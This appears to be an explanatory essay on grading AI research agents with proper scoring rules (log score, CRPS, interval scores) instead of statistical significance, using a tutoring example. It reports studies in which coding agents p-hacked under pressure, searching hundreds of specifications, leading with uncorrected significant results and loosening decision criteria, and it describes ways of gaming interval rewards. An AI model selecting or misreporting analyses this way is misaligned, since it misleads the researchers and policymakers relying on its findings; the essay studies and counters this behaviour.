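# Scoring AI research agents on calibrated effect-size estimates instead of statistical significance

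## What does a significance-based reward pay for?

An AI research agent is a large language model that uses tools to open data files and to write and run analysis code. It reads the output, revises the code and writes up a conclusion. Such agents already do a fair amount of empirical work. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from February and March 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of the economists among them, regularly used coding agents. Much of this empirical work is about whether an intervention (a drug, a law, a teaching method) changes an outcome, and by how much.

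Anyone who trains or compares such agents has to grade their answers with a reward, a number that is higher for better work. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that whatever behaviour preceded a high reward becomes more frequent. In evaluation, the model stays the same and the reward only ranks agents or answers, but a developer who keeps the top-ranked agent is still selecting for whatever the reward measures. Statistical significance is an obvious candidate for the reward in empirical research, since journals and readers have long treated a significant result as a sign that a study found something. Another candidate is accuracy about the size of the effect. These two rewards can rank the same work very differently, as a small example shows.

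### A tutoring programme with a small effect

Suppose a lottery picks 200 of 400 pupils for a tutoring programme, and the school district compares the two groups' test scores at the end of the year. The effect size is how much the programme changes scores. Researchers usually express it in standard deviations (SD) of the outcome so that they can compare results from different tests. One SD is roughly the typical distance between a pupil's score and the average. Suppose the true effect is small, 0.05 SD, which would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

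The study can only estimate the true effect, and the estimate will be off because the lottery put a few more strong pupils in one group. The standard error is the typical size of the error from sampling alone. For 400 pupils in two equal groups, it is about 0.10 SD, twice the size of the true effect. A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. If the study were repeated many times, 95% of such intervals would contain the true effect.

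The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the one observed if the true effect were exactly zero. It is often misread as the probability that the effect is zero. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 0.05. This happens exactly when the 95% interval excludes zero. With a standard error of 0.10 SD, an estimate has to be above 0.196 SD or below −0.196 SD to be significant.

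A study whose estimate exactly matches the true effect would report 0.05 SD, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.25 and a p-value of 0.62. It would earn nothing under a significance-based reward, which requires a p-value below 0.05. In this example, no estimate within 0.14 SD of the truth can earn a reward.

### What gets over the threshold

Estimates from repeated studies of the programme would follow a bell curve centred on 0.05 SD with a spread of 0.10. About 7.2% would fall above 0.196 and 0.7% below −0.196, so roughly 8% of the studies would earn the reward. Ignoring sign, these significant estimates would average 0.24 SD, nearly five times the true effect. About 9% of them would have the wrong sign and lead the district to conclude that tutoring harms pupils.

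The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin named both distortions in a 2014 paper, *Beyond Power Calculations*. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect, here 4.8. The sign error is the share of significant estimates that point the wrong way. Both depend on how large the true effect is compared with the standard error, as the same calculation shows for other effects at a standard error of 0.10 SD:

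| True effect (SD) | Studies reaching p < 0.05 | Average size of significant estimates (SD) | Exaggeration ratio | Significant estimates with wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.23 | – | – |
| 0.05 | 8% | 0.24 | 4.8 | 9% |
| 0.10 | 17% | 0.25 | 2.5 | 1% |
| 0.20 | 52% | 0.28 | 1.4 | under 0.1% |
| 0.30 | 85% | 0.33 | 1.1 | under 0.1% |

The middle column shows that a programme with no effect and one worth 0.10 SD produce rewarded estimates of almost the same size, because the threshold is 0.196 and most estimates that clear it are only slightly larger. Someone who sees only the rewarded estimates learns very little about tutoring, since the size of those estimates depends mostly on the study's standard error.

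The significance threshold works tolerably well when effects are large relative to the noise, as the much better results in the lower rows of the table show. A larger study would improve the results for any effect in the same way. With about 12,500 pupils, the standard error would shrink to 0.018 SD, four in five studies would detect the 0.05 SD effect, and the exaggeration ratio would drop to about 1.1. But an agent that receives a finished dataset cannot add pupils.

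The agent can raise its chance of reward by running more analyses. The table assumes a single analysis, fixed in advance and run once. Suppose instead that the agent tries ten independent analyses of a programme with no effect and reports the best. The chance that none of them reaches significance is 0.95 to the tenth power, or 60%, so at least one does 40% of the time. For the programme with a true effect of 0.05 SD, at least one does 56% of the time. Studying a real effect instead of a null one raises the chance of reward from 5% to 8%, whereas trying ten analyses instead of one raises it from 8% to 56%. Ten analyses of the same pupils would overlap and gain somewhat less than this, but nothing limits the agent to ten. The reward therefore encourages p-hacking, which means searching until a p-value falls below the threshold, far more than it encourages a good choice of topic.

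### What AI analysts do when the prompt asks for a finding

Several experiments in 2026 tested whether agents search in this way. In the most direct one, Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 randomised trials of an employment support programme, each with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes at two follow-ups, and set every effect to exactly zero. The prompt put fairly mild pressure on the agent. It asked for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study, and encouraged the agent to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory it was. An OpenAI model, GPT-6-Luna, returned a p-value below 0.05 in 97 of the 99 usable runs. GPT-6.1-Sol did so 88% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 54%. A single test fixed in advance would do so 5% of the time.

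Because the simulated trials might seem artificial, the economists repeated the exercise on data from three published experiments. They shuffled the treatment or invented one, so it could not have had any effect. GPT-6-Luna again reported significance in 97% of 102 runs.

They then added a real effect to the simulation, so that the programme raised employment after twelve months by 6.2 percentage points, or 0.127 SD, with some spillover into hours, earnings and training. The agent reported a significant result in all 99 runs, though in 12 of them it had picked an outcome that the programme did not affect. The agent would have earned a significance-based reward in 98% of runs without an effect and 100% of runs with one, which makes the reward nearly worthless as a measure of whether the agent found anything. The problem was how the agent chose among its programs. The code itself was sound,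 since the same programs gave significant results only 4.1 to 5.9% of the time on fresh data without any effect.

Gunsilius and colleagues observed this choice of analyses more closely in a classic dataset, the survey of 410 fast-food restaurants that economists David Card and Alan Krueger used in their 1994 study of New Jersey's minimum wage. They asked GPT-6-Luna for the "most statistically compelling finding" among the analyses it could justify, then reran it from scratch on 3,000 random subsamples of 150 restaurants. Across the 2,983 reruns whose final program they recovered, the reported p-values cluster just below 0.05. The most influential decisions were how to measure employment and whether to adjust for differences between restaurant chains. The model chose each option at least twice, and up to 12.6 times, as often when that option gave the most significant result.

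Besides significance, something like a default also influenced the agent's choice of employment measure. It used full-time equivalents without managers 39% of the time even when another measure would have given a smaller p-value. Two other models reviewed the final analyses and judged up to 99.5% of them methodologically sound, so a grader who reads only the finished code would find almost nothing to object to.

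A reward based on the headline p-value would have given full credit even when an agent corrected for multiple testing further down in its report. In the zero-effect simulations, GPT-6.1-Sol and both Claude models applied such a correction to nearly all of their significant findings, and by their own count had run a median of 312 to 378 tests. But they never returned the corrected p-value as the requested finding. The openings of their written reports, and of GPT-6-Luna's, gave the corrected value for only 7 to 25% of significant findings, depending on the model.

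### How general is the habit?

All of these prompts asked for something compelling. Agents that receive a plain question are more restrained. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2-Codex eleven datasets from published research, each with a yes-or-no question, and asked for an answer from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes). They told it to answer "No" if a relationship lacked consistent statistical significance. They also made versions of each dataset with every column shuffled separately, which destroys any association, and collected 100 answers for each. The average answer on shuffled data was a "no" for all eleven datasets, ranging from 7 to 32.

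Rewolinski and colleagues traced most of the false "yes" answers to two causes. In a shuffled dataset on extramarital affairs, the agent obtained p-values of 0.78 and 0.87 and answered 80, apparently taking large p-values as strong evidence. In a shuffled dataset on chimpanzees cracking nuts, an ordinary regression showed no significant effect of age, sex or help from another animal. A second model, designed for counts, gave p = 0.012 for sex but again showed no significant effect of age or help, and the agent answered 60, a "weak yes". Confidence ratings from a second agent did not flag the bad runs. This agent estimated how often a rerun would give a more positive answer, and on shuffled data its estimates correlated only 0.18 with the actual rate.

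*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) separates false findings caused by inability from those in which something other than the evidence shapes the conclusion. The affairs run looks like inability and the chimpanzee run like selection. Better AI models will presumably misread fewer p-values, but greater skill doesn't reduce the reward for picking the favourable statistical model, and may well make the search for it more efficient.

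Some evidence suggests that pressure changes what an agent concludes more than what it estimates. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each on the question of whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Under a neutral prompt, Claude Code looked more cautious than people. Confidence intervals included zero for 77% of its estimates, compared with 61% for Codex and 59% in a sample of 20 human research teams. Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 2 of 20 runs and Codex in 3.

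The agents then received a confirmatory prompt to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's "support" verdicts rose from 2 to 18 out of 20, but its estimates barely changed. The share that was significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, went from 18.7% to 26.0%, with overlapping margins of error. Codex's "support" verdicts rose from 3 to 5, and its estimates did not change appreciably either.

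Alizadeh and colleagues found the mechanism in the agents' written plans. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans had a section with an explicit decision rule, for example that at least four of six coefficients must be negative and significant. Under the confirmatory prompt, 12 of the 20 plans had no criterion, and at least ten of those runs ended in "support". Agents less often loosened the criterion openly, though one run counted p = 0.10 as support. A grader who rewards the verdict gets different wording but about the same estimates, which the grader could have scored instead.

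The evidence on prior beliefs has changed within a few months. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, a short paragraph of either pro- or anti-immigration belief, without telling it to reach any particular result. Each agent fitted 100 specifications (combinations of outcome, sample and model) and chose one to report. The gap between the two groups' average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views on the same question. A smaller gap appeared even after Miao et al. randomly broke the link between immigration and welfare attitudes in the data. An analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, and 86% of the analyses passed a methodological review by another model.

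Gunsilius and colleagues reran this design with the same prompts. They reproduced the result with Sonnet 4.6, but with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result in the direction of its assigned belief. Alizadeh and colleagues also saw no shift in estimates when they told their agents to hold an anti-immigration view. Unlike the agents in the study by Miao's team, theirs did not have to pick a single result out of 100, which may explain part of the difference. But Gunsilius and colleagues kept that requirement, and the effect still disappeared in the newer models. Stated beliefs seem to influence recent models much less than they did older ones.

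The finding that agents favour significance itself has held up better, at least for GPT-6-Luna. In another test by Gunsilius and colleagues, a researcher at a fictitious pro-immigration think tank asked this model for the most compelling finding for a policy brief. The agent led with a negative association between immigration and support for the unemployed, the opposite of what the client would want, because among six outcomes it had "the clearest negative estimate". On subsamples of the data, it chose that analysis about 2.4 times as often when the result looked favourable as it did overall.

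Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved differently on the minimum-wage data. It chose an analysis equally often whether or not the p-value was favourable, and in one log it declined to lead with the most significant of about 30 results because that would overstate the evidence. Disguising the variables and dates made no real difference, although the model mentioned the Card and Krueger study in 18.7% of its runs and so might have recognised the famous dataset. The same model reported false findings in 74% of the zero-effect trials, and nobody has yet explained why its restraint depends on the task.

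Miao and colleagues summarise *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, a Stanford working paper of February 2026 by Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, along with one similar study. They read the two as showing that explicit prompting can push agents into inflating their estimates, while neutral or merely directional wording produces only modest shifts. That fits the rest of the evidence fairly well. Current agents do not p-hack routinely, but many do when the request makes a striking result the goal.

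None of these experiments trained a model on a significance-based reward, so the effects of such training can only be inferred. Rewarding p below 0.05 amounts to repeating the request for a compelling finding over many thousands of tasks, while also changing the model's parameters. Agents can already search for such findings, and training makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, so this reward would probably make them search more often.

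### Could one repair the p-value instead?

The natural reply is to keep the reward and correct for the search. Gunsilius and colleagues offer a method for this, which exploits the fact that an agent, unlike a human analyst, can start again with no memory of its earlier work. Call the agent's reported p-value u. The method runs the agent's finished code on many random subsamples and sorts them into those where the code gives a p-value of u or less and those where it does not. It then reruns the whole agent on both groups and counts how often it settles on the same analysis again. With a₁ for that frequency in the favourable group and a₀ in the other, the corrected p-value is

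u·a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀).

If the agent's choice ignores the results, a₁ equals a₀ and the formula returns u. In the minimum-wage example, u was 0.0252, and GPT-6-Luna chose its original analysis again in 12.6% of favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the others, so the corrected value is 0.0433. In the zero-effect simulations, the method cut false findings from 98% to 5.1% but required 640 reruns per analysis. It also misses some real effects. With 240 reruns, it detected the 6.2-point employment effect in half of the trials, while a test fixed in advance would have detected it in 79%.

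Basing the reward on corrected p-values, or requiring the agent to commit to one analysis before it sees the data, would remove most of the gain from searching. Neither would fix the exaggeration in the tutoring programme example, where the calculation already assumed that an honest analyst ran one valid test once. The estimates that earned the reward were still almost five times too large, because the reward went only to estimates that cleared a threshold.

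The alternative is to drop the threshold and grade the estimate. The agent reports its estimate of the effect and its uncertainty, perhaps 0.05 SD give or take 0.10 for the tutoring programme. A proper scoring rule then sets the reward by comparing the report with later data, such as a replication in another district or the scores of pupils whose data the agent never saw. Under such a rule, the agent maximises its expected score by reporting what it believes. An agent that tried 300 specifications and reported the most impressive result, 0.24 SD, would on average score worse than an equally confident agent that reported 0.05, because later studies of the programme will average about 0.05.

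## Which scores make an honest estimate the best report?

Comparing a report with later data does not by itself make honesty the best policy. Some natural-looking scores pay an agent for claiming more certainty than it has, or for quoting a number it does not believe. Proper scoring rules avoid this flaw. To define them exactly, let P be the probability distribution that the agent reports for the effect, and Q the one it actually believes. When the later value y arrives, the agent receives the reward S(P, y). Before that, it can only average the possible rewards, giving each value of y the weight that its belief Q gives it. Write S(P, Q) for this expected reward. The scoring rule S is proper if

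S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every report P and every belief Q,

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. In other words, whatever the agent believes, no report has a higher expected reward than the belief itself. Under a strictly proper rule, every other report has a lower one.

Because the inequality is about expected rewards, a dishonest report can still earn more than an honest one on a single task by luck. The definition also takes the agent's belief as given, so an agent that sincerely expects tutoring to add 0.24 SD does best by reporting that, and loses reward only when the later data show a smaller effect. A significance-based reward doesn't fit this scheme, because the agent collects it before y exists, so its beliefs about y don't affect the reward.

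The idea comes from weather forecasting. Meteorologists had argued for half a century about how to grade forecasts when Brier (1950) proposed a rule in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. A forecaster who gives rain a probability p receives a penalty of (p − y)², where y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the probability is q therefore expects a penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when the forecaster reports p = q. According to Waghmare and Ziegel's *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". I. J. Good proposed the log score in 1952, John McCarthy stated the general condition for such rules in 1956, and Leonard Savage built a theory of subjective probability on them in 1971.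 Gneiting and Raftery (2005) extended the theory to almost any kind of outcome in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, and their 2007 journal version is now the standard reference.

### Scoring a single number

The simplest report is one number, x. Squared error is the penalty (x − y)², so the reward is its negative. Suppose the agent's belief about y has mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

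(x − y)² = (x − μ)² + 2(x − μ)(μ − y) + (μ − y)², and therefore

E(x − y)² = (x − μ)² + σ²,

where E stands for the average under the agent's belief. The middle term drops out because μ − y averages zero. What remains is smallest at x = μ, so the best answer to squared error is the mean.

For absolute error, the distance between x and y, the best answer is the median. Moving x slightly to the right brings it closer to every outcome on its right and further from every outcome on its left. This lowers the expected error as long as more than half of the probability lies to the right, so the best x has half of the probability on each side.

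The mean and median are the same for a symmetric bell curve, but they can differ a lot for an agent that thinks a programme probably does nothing. Suppose the agent gives an 80% chance to an effect of exactly zero and a 20% chance to an effect of 0.25 SD. The mean of its belief is 0.05 SD and the median is 0. It should report the mean if it is scored by squared error and the median if it is scored by absolute error, even though its belief is the same.

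*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows how badly such a mismatch can mislead. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and compared three forecasters. The "statistician" knew the process and reported the true mean for each day, the "optimist" always said 5, and the "pessimist" always said 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, at 5.07, compared with 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But under absolute error the pessimist narrowly beat the statistician, 0.96 to 0.97, because the price distribution was so lopsided that its median was less than half its mean. When Gneiting divided each error by the forecast, the optimist won.

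The statistician had reported a quantity that does not minimize these scores on average. A fourth forecaster, who knew the same process and tailored each report to the score in use, reduced the absolute error to 0.86. Gneiting concludes that forecasters need either to know the score in advance or to be asked for a specific quantity, such as the mean, and judged by a score that suits it. Savage had already shown that, under mild conditions, the scores that suit the mean are the penalties of the form φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x), where φ is a convex (bowl-shaped) function and φ′ is its slope. Squared error is the case φ(x) = x². Telling an AI agent to "estimate the effect" is therefore incomplete, because it specifies neither the score nor the quantity to report.

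Even with a perfect match, a single number cannot show how confident the agent is. In the formula for expected squared error, σ² is the same whatever the agent reports. Two agents might both report 0.05 SD for the tutoring programme, one after a study of 400 pupils (σ = 0.10) and the other after a study of 12,500 (σ = 0.018). They would get the same score against any later value. But if the district would only pay for an effect above 0.10 SD, it needs to know the chance of such an effect, which for bell-shaped beliefs is 31% according to the first agent and 0.3% according to the second. Squared error on the mean of a reported distribution is proper but not strictly proper, because every distribution with the right mean gets the same, best expected score.

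### Two repairs that fail

The agent should therefore report a distribution. A normal distribution (a bell curve) is convenient because it takes only two numbers to state, the mean m and the standard deviation s. The score then has to reward honest reporting of s as well as m.

A penalty of (y − m)² + s² encourages the agent to understate its uncertainty. Lindgren (2026) explains why in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*. If the agent believes y has mean μ and standard deviation σ, its expected penalty is (μ − m)² + σ² + s², which is smallest at m = μ and s = 0. The agent therefore does best by reporting its true mean and claiming to be certain of it. The penalty looks appealing because it resembles the textbook formula of squared bias plus variance, but the agent can set s to whatever it likes. Gneiting and Raftery point out the same flaw in a model-selection criterion that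 statisticians published in the 1990s.

Gneiting and Raftery show that an honest estimate is also not the best report when the reward is the height of the reported curve at the later value, that is, its probability density there. This score rewards an agent for putting a lot of probability near the right answer, but it also rewards overconfidence. In the tutoring example, if the agent believes 0.05 with σ = 0.10, an honest report has an expected density of 2.82. As the agent shrinks s towards zero, the expected density rises to 3.99, so claiming near-certainty increases the expected reward by 41%.

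### The log score

Taking the logarithm of the density removes the temptation. For a normal report, the log score is

log score = −ln s − ½ ln(2π) − (y − m)² / (2s²).

A narrow report scores better on the first term, but the last term penalizes any miss, measured in units of the stated s. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) treats this balance between rewarding justified sharpness and penalizing unjustified confidence as a general principle of proper scores.

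To find the best report, average over the agent's belief, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The result from squared error supplies the last term:

expected log score = −ln s − ½ ln(2π) − [σ² + (μ − m)²] / (2s²).

For any s, the expression is largest at m = μ. Its slope in s is then −1/s + σ²/s³, which is positive when s is below σ and negative when s is above it, so the expected score peaks at s = σ. The agent therefore does best by reporting its true mean and uncertainty. The derivation uses only the belief's μ and σ, so the result holds even if the belief is lopsided, as long as the format requires a normal report.

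A log score can be positive, because the density of a narrow curve can exceed 1. The zero point is arbitrary because it depends on the unit. If the district measured effects in test points instead of SDs, with 100 points to the SD, every log score would drop by ln 100, or about 4.6, so only differences between reports on the same outcome matter.

### The continuous ranked probability score

The other widely used score for a reported distribution is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which dates from the 1970s. It applies Brier's rule to every possible threshold. A report implies a probability F(z) that the effect is at most z. Once the later value arrives, the statement "the effect is at most z" is either true or false, and the report pays the squared difference between F(z) and 1 or 0. CRPS is the total over all thresholds:

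CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. It is a penalty, so the reward is its negative.

An equivalent formula is easier to interpret. If X and X′ are two independent draws from the reported distribution,

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) interprets the first term as the expected absolute error of a draw from the report, and the second as a reduction equal to half the report's own spread. If the report has no spread, the second term is zero and CRPS is just the absolute error. CRPS is therefore in the outcome's units, here SDs of test scores, so a full distribution can be compared directly with a point estimate.

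For a normal report, let z = (y − m)/s, the miss in units of the stated standard deviation. Write φ(z) for the standard bell curve's height at z and Φ(z) for the area to its left. The first term of the formula is s[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z)] and the refund is s/√π, so

CRPS = s · [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π].

Lindgren's proof that CRPS is strictly proper is similar to the one for squared error. If the agent believes the effect is at most z with probability G(z) and reports F(z), its expected penalty is the sum of ∫(F − G)² dz and ∫G(1 − G) dz. The report affects only the first term, which is zero only when the report matches the belief.

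### Three reports on the tutoring programme

Suppose the study of 400 pupils gave an estimate of 0.24 SD, the average size of a significant result in this example. One agent takes the estimate at face value and reports 0.24 with an SD of 0.10. A second agent combines the estimate with its prior expectation that effects of such programmes scatter around zero with an SD of 0.10, and reports 0.12 with an SD of 0.071. A later study, large enough to measure the effect almost exactly, finds 0.05.

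The first agent missed by 1.9 of its stated SDs. Its log score is −0.42, which is 2.30 for narrowness, minus the constant 0.92, minus 1.9²/2 = 1.81 for the miss. The second agent missed by about one stated SD and scores 2.65 − 0.92 − 0.49 = 1.24. The difference of 1.66 means that the second agent's shrunken report gave the later value about 5.3 times the density that the first agent's report did. CRPS also ranks the second agent higher, with a penalty of 0.042 SD against 0.136 SD for the first.

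One outcome is not enough to show which habit is better. If the later study had found 0.30 instead, the face-value report would have scored 1.20 and the shrunken one −1.49. Shrinking improves the average score only if true effects cluster near zero.

A third agent reports 0.24 as well but claims an SD of only 0.02, perhaps because a bug in its code counted each pupil many times. The later value is now 9.5 stated SDs away:

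| Report (mean, SD) | Log score (higher is better) | CRPS in SD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12, 0.071 | 1.24 | 0.042 |
| 0.24, 0.10 | −0.42 | 0.136 |
| 0.24, 0.02 | −42.1 | 0.179 |

Under the log score, false precision lowers the third agent's score by 41.7 points. The second agent would need 25 tasks like this one to build a lead that large over the first. Under CRPS, the same false precision adds only 0.043 SD to the third agent's score, less than half the gap between the first two agents on this task. If the third agent had claimed complete certainty, its CRPS would have been 0.19, the distance between 0.24 and 0.05, while its log score would have been minus infinity. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) treats it as an advantage of CRPS that the penalty stays finite even when the forecaster gave the outcome zero probability.

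The log score and CRPS both penalize misses without an upper limit. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, show that when the report is a normal distribution, the log score's penalty grows with the square of the miss and CRPS's grows in proportion to it. In their example, one of two models predicts the first variable much more precisely, but both miss the second by more than five stated SDs. The less precise model scores better under both rules because its miss on the second variable is slightly smaller. Bolin and Wallin propose a version of CRPS that is still proper but ignores distance beyond a chosen limit.

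Much of the log score's severity comes from the normal format's extremely thin tails. Suppose the third agent could have included a 1% chance that its analysis was wrong, with the effect in that case following a distribution centered on zero with an SD of 0.3. The later value would then have had a small but reasonable density, and the log score would have been −4.3 instead of −42.1. Agents do make coding errors, so a format that lets them account for that possibility seems wise whenever the log score sets the reward.

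### Overconfidence, distance and scale

The tutoring reports differ in both mean and spread. To isolate the spread, suppose that an agent reports the right mean but misstates its SD by a constant factor on every task. The formulas for the two expected scores give the following losses compared with an honest report:

| Stated SD relative to the honest one | Loss in expected log score | Increase in expected CRPS |
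|---|---|---|
| zero (complete certainty) | infinite | 41% |
| one quarter | 6.11 | 21% |
| half | 0.81 | 8% |
| double | 0.32 | 16% |
| four times | 0.92 | 83% |

Under the log score, halving the SD adds two and a half times as much to the expected penalty as doubling it. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves a similar result for yes-or-no outcomes. If the true probability of an event is 70%, forecasts of 50% and 90% are equally far off, and Brier's rule gives them the same expected penalty, but the log score gives the more cautious 50% forecast a smaller one.

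*Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022), an epidemiologists' guide to forecast evaluation, describes CRPS as lenient towards both overconfidence and underconfidence, to a similar degree. This is fair for small errors, but by the ratios in the table, CRPS is more lenient towards overconfidence. The guide treats the choice of score as a practical one, and suggests the log score for hospital beds, where planners may prefer too much caution to too much confidence. Similar reasoning applies to agents that exaggerate effects, because a district that reads 0.24 ± 0.02 is unlikely to consider running a second study.

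The two scores also treat near misses differently. Bosse and colleagues describe two forecasters who each give a probability of 0.35 to a football team scoring two goals. The first spreads the remaining probability over neighbouring numbers, while the second puts much of it far away. When the team scores two, both get the same log score, because it depends only on the probability given to what happened, but the first gets a better CRPS.

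Statisticians disagree about whether this sensitivity to distance is an advantage. Gneiting and Raftery quote José Bernardo, who argued in 1979 that only the probability a scientist gives to a small interval around the true value should count. He also showed that, under regularity conditions, the log score is essentially the only proper score with this property. Gneiting and Raftery call his view debatable and note that atmospheric scientists have argued the opposite. For effect sizes, distance probably should count. A report that puts its remaining probability at 0.10 SD is more useful to the district than one that puts it at 0.80, even if both gave the true effect, 0.05, the same density.

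Because the log score depends on the forecast density at a single point, agents can also exploit it when the later values are rounded. Gneiting and Raftery describe a 2005 forecasting competition in which the targets could take only certain values, so entrants under the log score gained by placing very tall, narrow spikes on those values. Published effects are often rounded to two decimals, so an agent free to submit any density could place spikes at 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06 and earn an arbitrarily high score without knowing anything more about tutoring. CRPS avoids this problem, as does a log score that uses the probability of each rounded value instead of the density.

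When an evaluator averages over many studies, some scores give noisy studies more weight than others do. If an agent halves its stated SD, the expected log score falls by 0.81 whether the study has 400 pupils or 12,500. Expected CRPS rises by 0.0046 SD for the small study and by 0.0008 for the large one. An average CRPS therefore depends mostly on how the agent handles noisy studies, which Bolin and Wallin show can produce odd rankings. They propose a scaled CRPS, which divides the expected miss by the report's spread and remains proper. They also concede that dependence on scale is sometimes desirable. A district that spends the same amount per pupil on every programme may care equally about an error of 0.05 SD wherever it occurs, and ordinary CRPS matches that preference fairly well.

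### Why there are so many proper scores

Gneiting and Raftery's general theorem about which scores are proper is easiest to see with Brier's rule for a yes-or-no question, written as a reward. An honest forecaster who believes the probability of "yes" is q expects a reward of −q(1 − q). Plotted against q, this is a bowl-shaped curve that falls from 0 at either end to −0.25 in the middle. For a fixed report p, the expected reward is q times the reward for "yes" plus 1 − q times the reward for "no", which is a straight line in q. The line touches the curve at q = p, where the report is honest. For the score to be proper, the line must never rise above the curve, because otherwise someone with a different belief would gain by reporting p.

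A curve with such a line at every point is convex. Conversely, the tangent lines of any convex curve give a proper scoring rule. McCarthy and Savage established this for outcomes in a finite number of categories, and Gneiting and Raftery proved a version that covers continuous quantities such as effect sizes. The gap between the curve and the line is the expected score lost by misreporting, which is (p − q)² for Brier's rule.

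The convex shape gives agents a reason to work carefully as well as to report honestly. New evidence can move a belief either way, but because the curve is bowl-shaped, the expected score averaged over the possible new beliefs is at least as high as the expected score under the old one. An agent therefore never expects to lower its score by learning more before it reports. For a normal belief with standard deviation σ, the expected log score of an honest report is −ln σ − 1.42. Suppose last year's test scores correlate 0.7 with this year's. Adjusting for them would cut the tutoring study's standard error from 0.10 to about 0.071. For an agent that relies on the data alone, this would add 0.34 to the expected score, whether or not the new estimate is statistically significant.

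Since there are infinitely many convex curves, there are infinitely many proper scores. All of them put a perfectly honest and well-informed agent first in the long run, but Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper scores can rank imperfect agents differently even with unlimited data. In the table of misstated SDs, an agent that always states half its honest SD beats one that always states double its honest SD under CRPS, but loses to it under the log score. A developer therefore has to decide which mistakes matter more before comparing agents. If the main worry is false precision about small effects, the log score is the better choice of the two.

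## How are intervals scored, and what stops an agent from widening them?

The log score and CRPS both need a complete distribution, but empirical researchers more often report an estimate with an interval. An AI agent can do the same in one line, for example "0.12 SD, 90% interval 0.00 to 0.24", which means it believes the range has a 90% chance of containing the later value. The width shows how uncertain the agent is, so the reward must be highest on average when the width matches the agent's belief. Otherwise the agent may engage in interval inflation, stating wider intervals than its belief warrants so that the later value is less likely to fall outside them.

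### Rules that an agent can game

Suppose the agent earns 1 when its interval contains the later value and 0 otherwise. An interval from minus infinity to plus infinity would always earn 1. In practice, an interval from −10 to 10 SD would too, since no school programme has an effect outside that range.

The grader might instead look at many questions together and reward the agent if exactly 90% of its intervals contain the later value. The agent can then give infinite intervals for nine questions out of ten and an empty interval for the tenth. This achieves exactly 90% coverage without giving the district any information about any programme.

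Adding average width to the comparison only partly helps, because an agent can shorten its average interval without making better estimates. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that set the width of intervals from a model's past errors, usually uses this comparison. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two doctors who estimate recovery times for patients, of whom 60% recover within four years and 80% within five. Alice tells every patient "0 to 4 years". Bob tells three quarters of his patients "0 to 5 years" and the rest, picked at random, that they will recover immediately. Both doctors are right for 60% of patients, but Bob's intervals average 3.75 years and Alice's 4, so Bob looks better. In simulated data with errors clustered around two separate values, the same trick shortened the average interval by about 3%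 without reducing coverage.

Leaving some intervals empty doesn't always reduce the average width. With a single bell-shaped belief, an agent that leaves 4% of its intervals empty has to widen the others so much that the average width rises by 9%. But an agent that sees many studies can choose which intervals to leave empty. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 steps of a process whose next value is sometimes easy and sometimes hard to predict, and compared the natural 95% interval with one built to minimize average width at the same overall coverage. The second interval shrinks to a single point whenever the uncertainty is greatest, because those intervals would otherwise be the widest. It covered 94.98% of the outcomes with an average width of 3.79, compared with 95.01% and 4.00 for the natural interval.

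Min and colleagues propose measuring how much the interval changes when the same method runs again on the same input. This would catch Bob but miss an agent that consistently gives up on the noisiest studies, because a rerun would produce the same useless interval.

### Coverage minus a charge for width

The grader could also combine the two criteria in a single reward, paying 1 for a hit and subtracting a charge c for each SD of width:

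reward = 1{l ≤ y ≤ u} − c(u − l),

where l and u are the ends of the interval. An infinite interval now costs an infinite amount. Unfortunately, this rule distorts the width in a different way.

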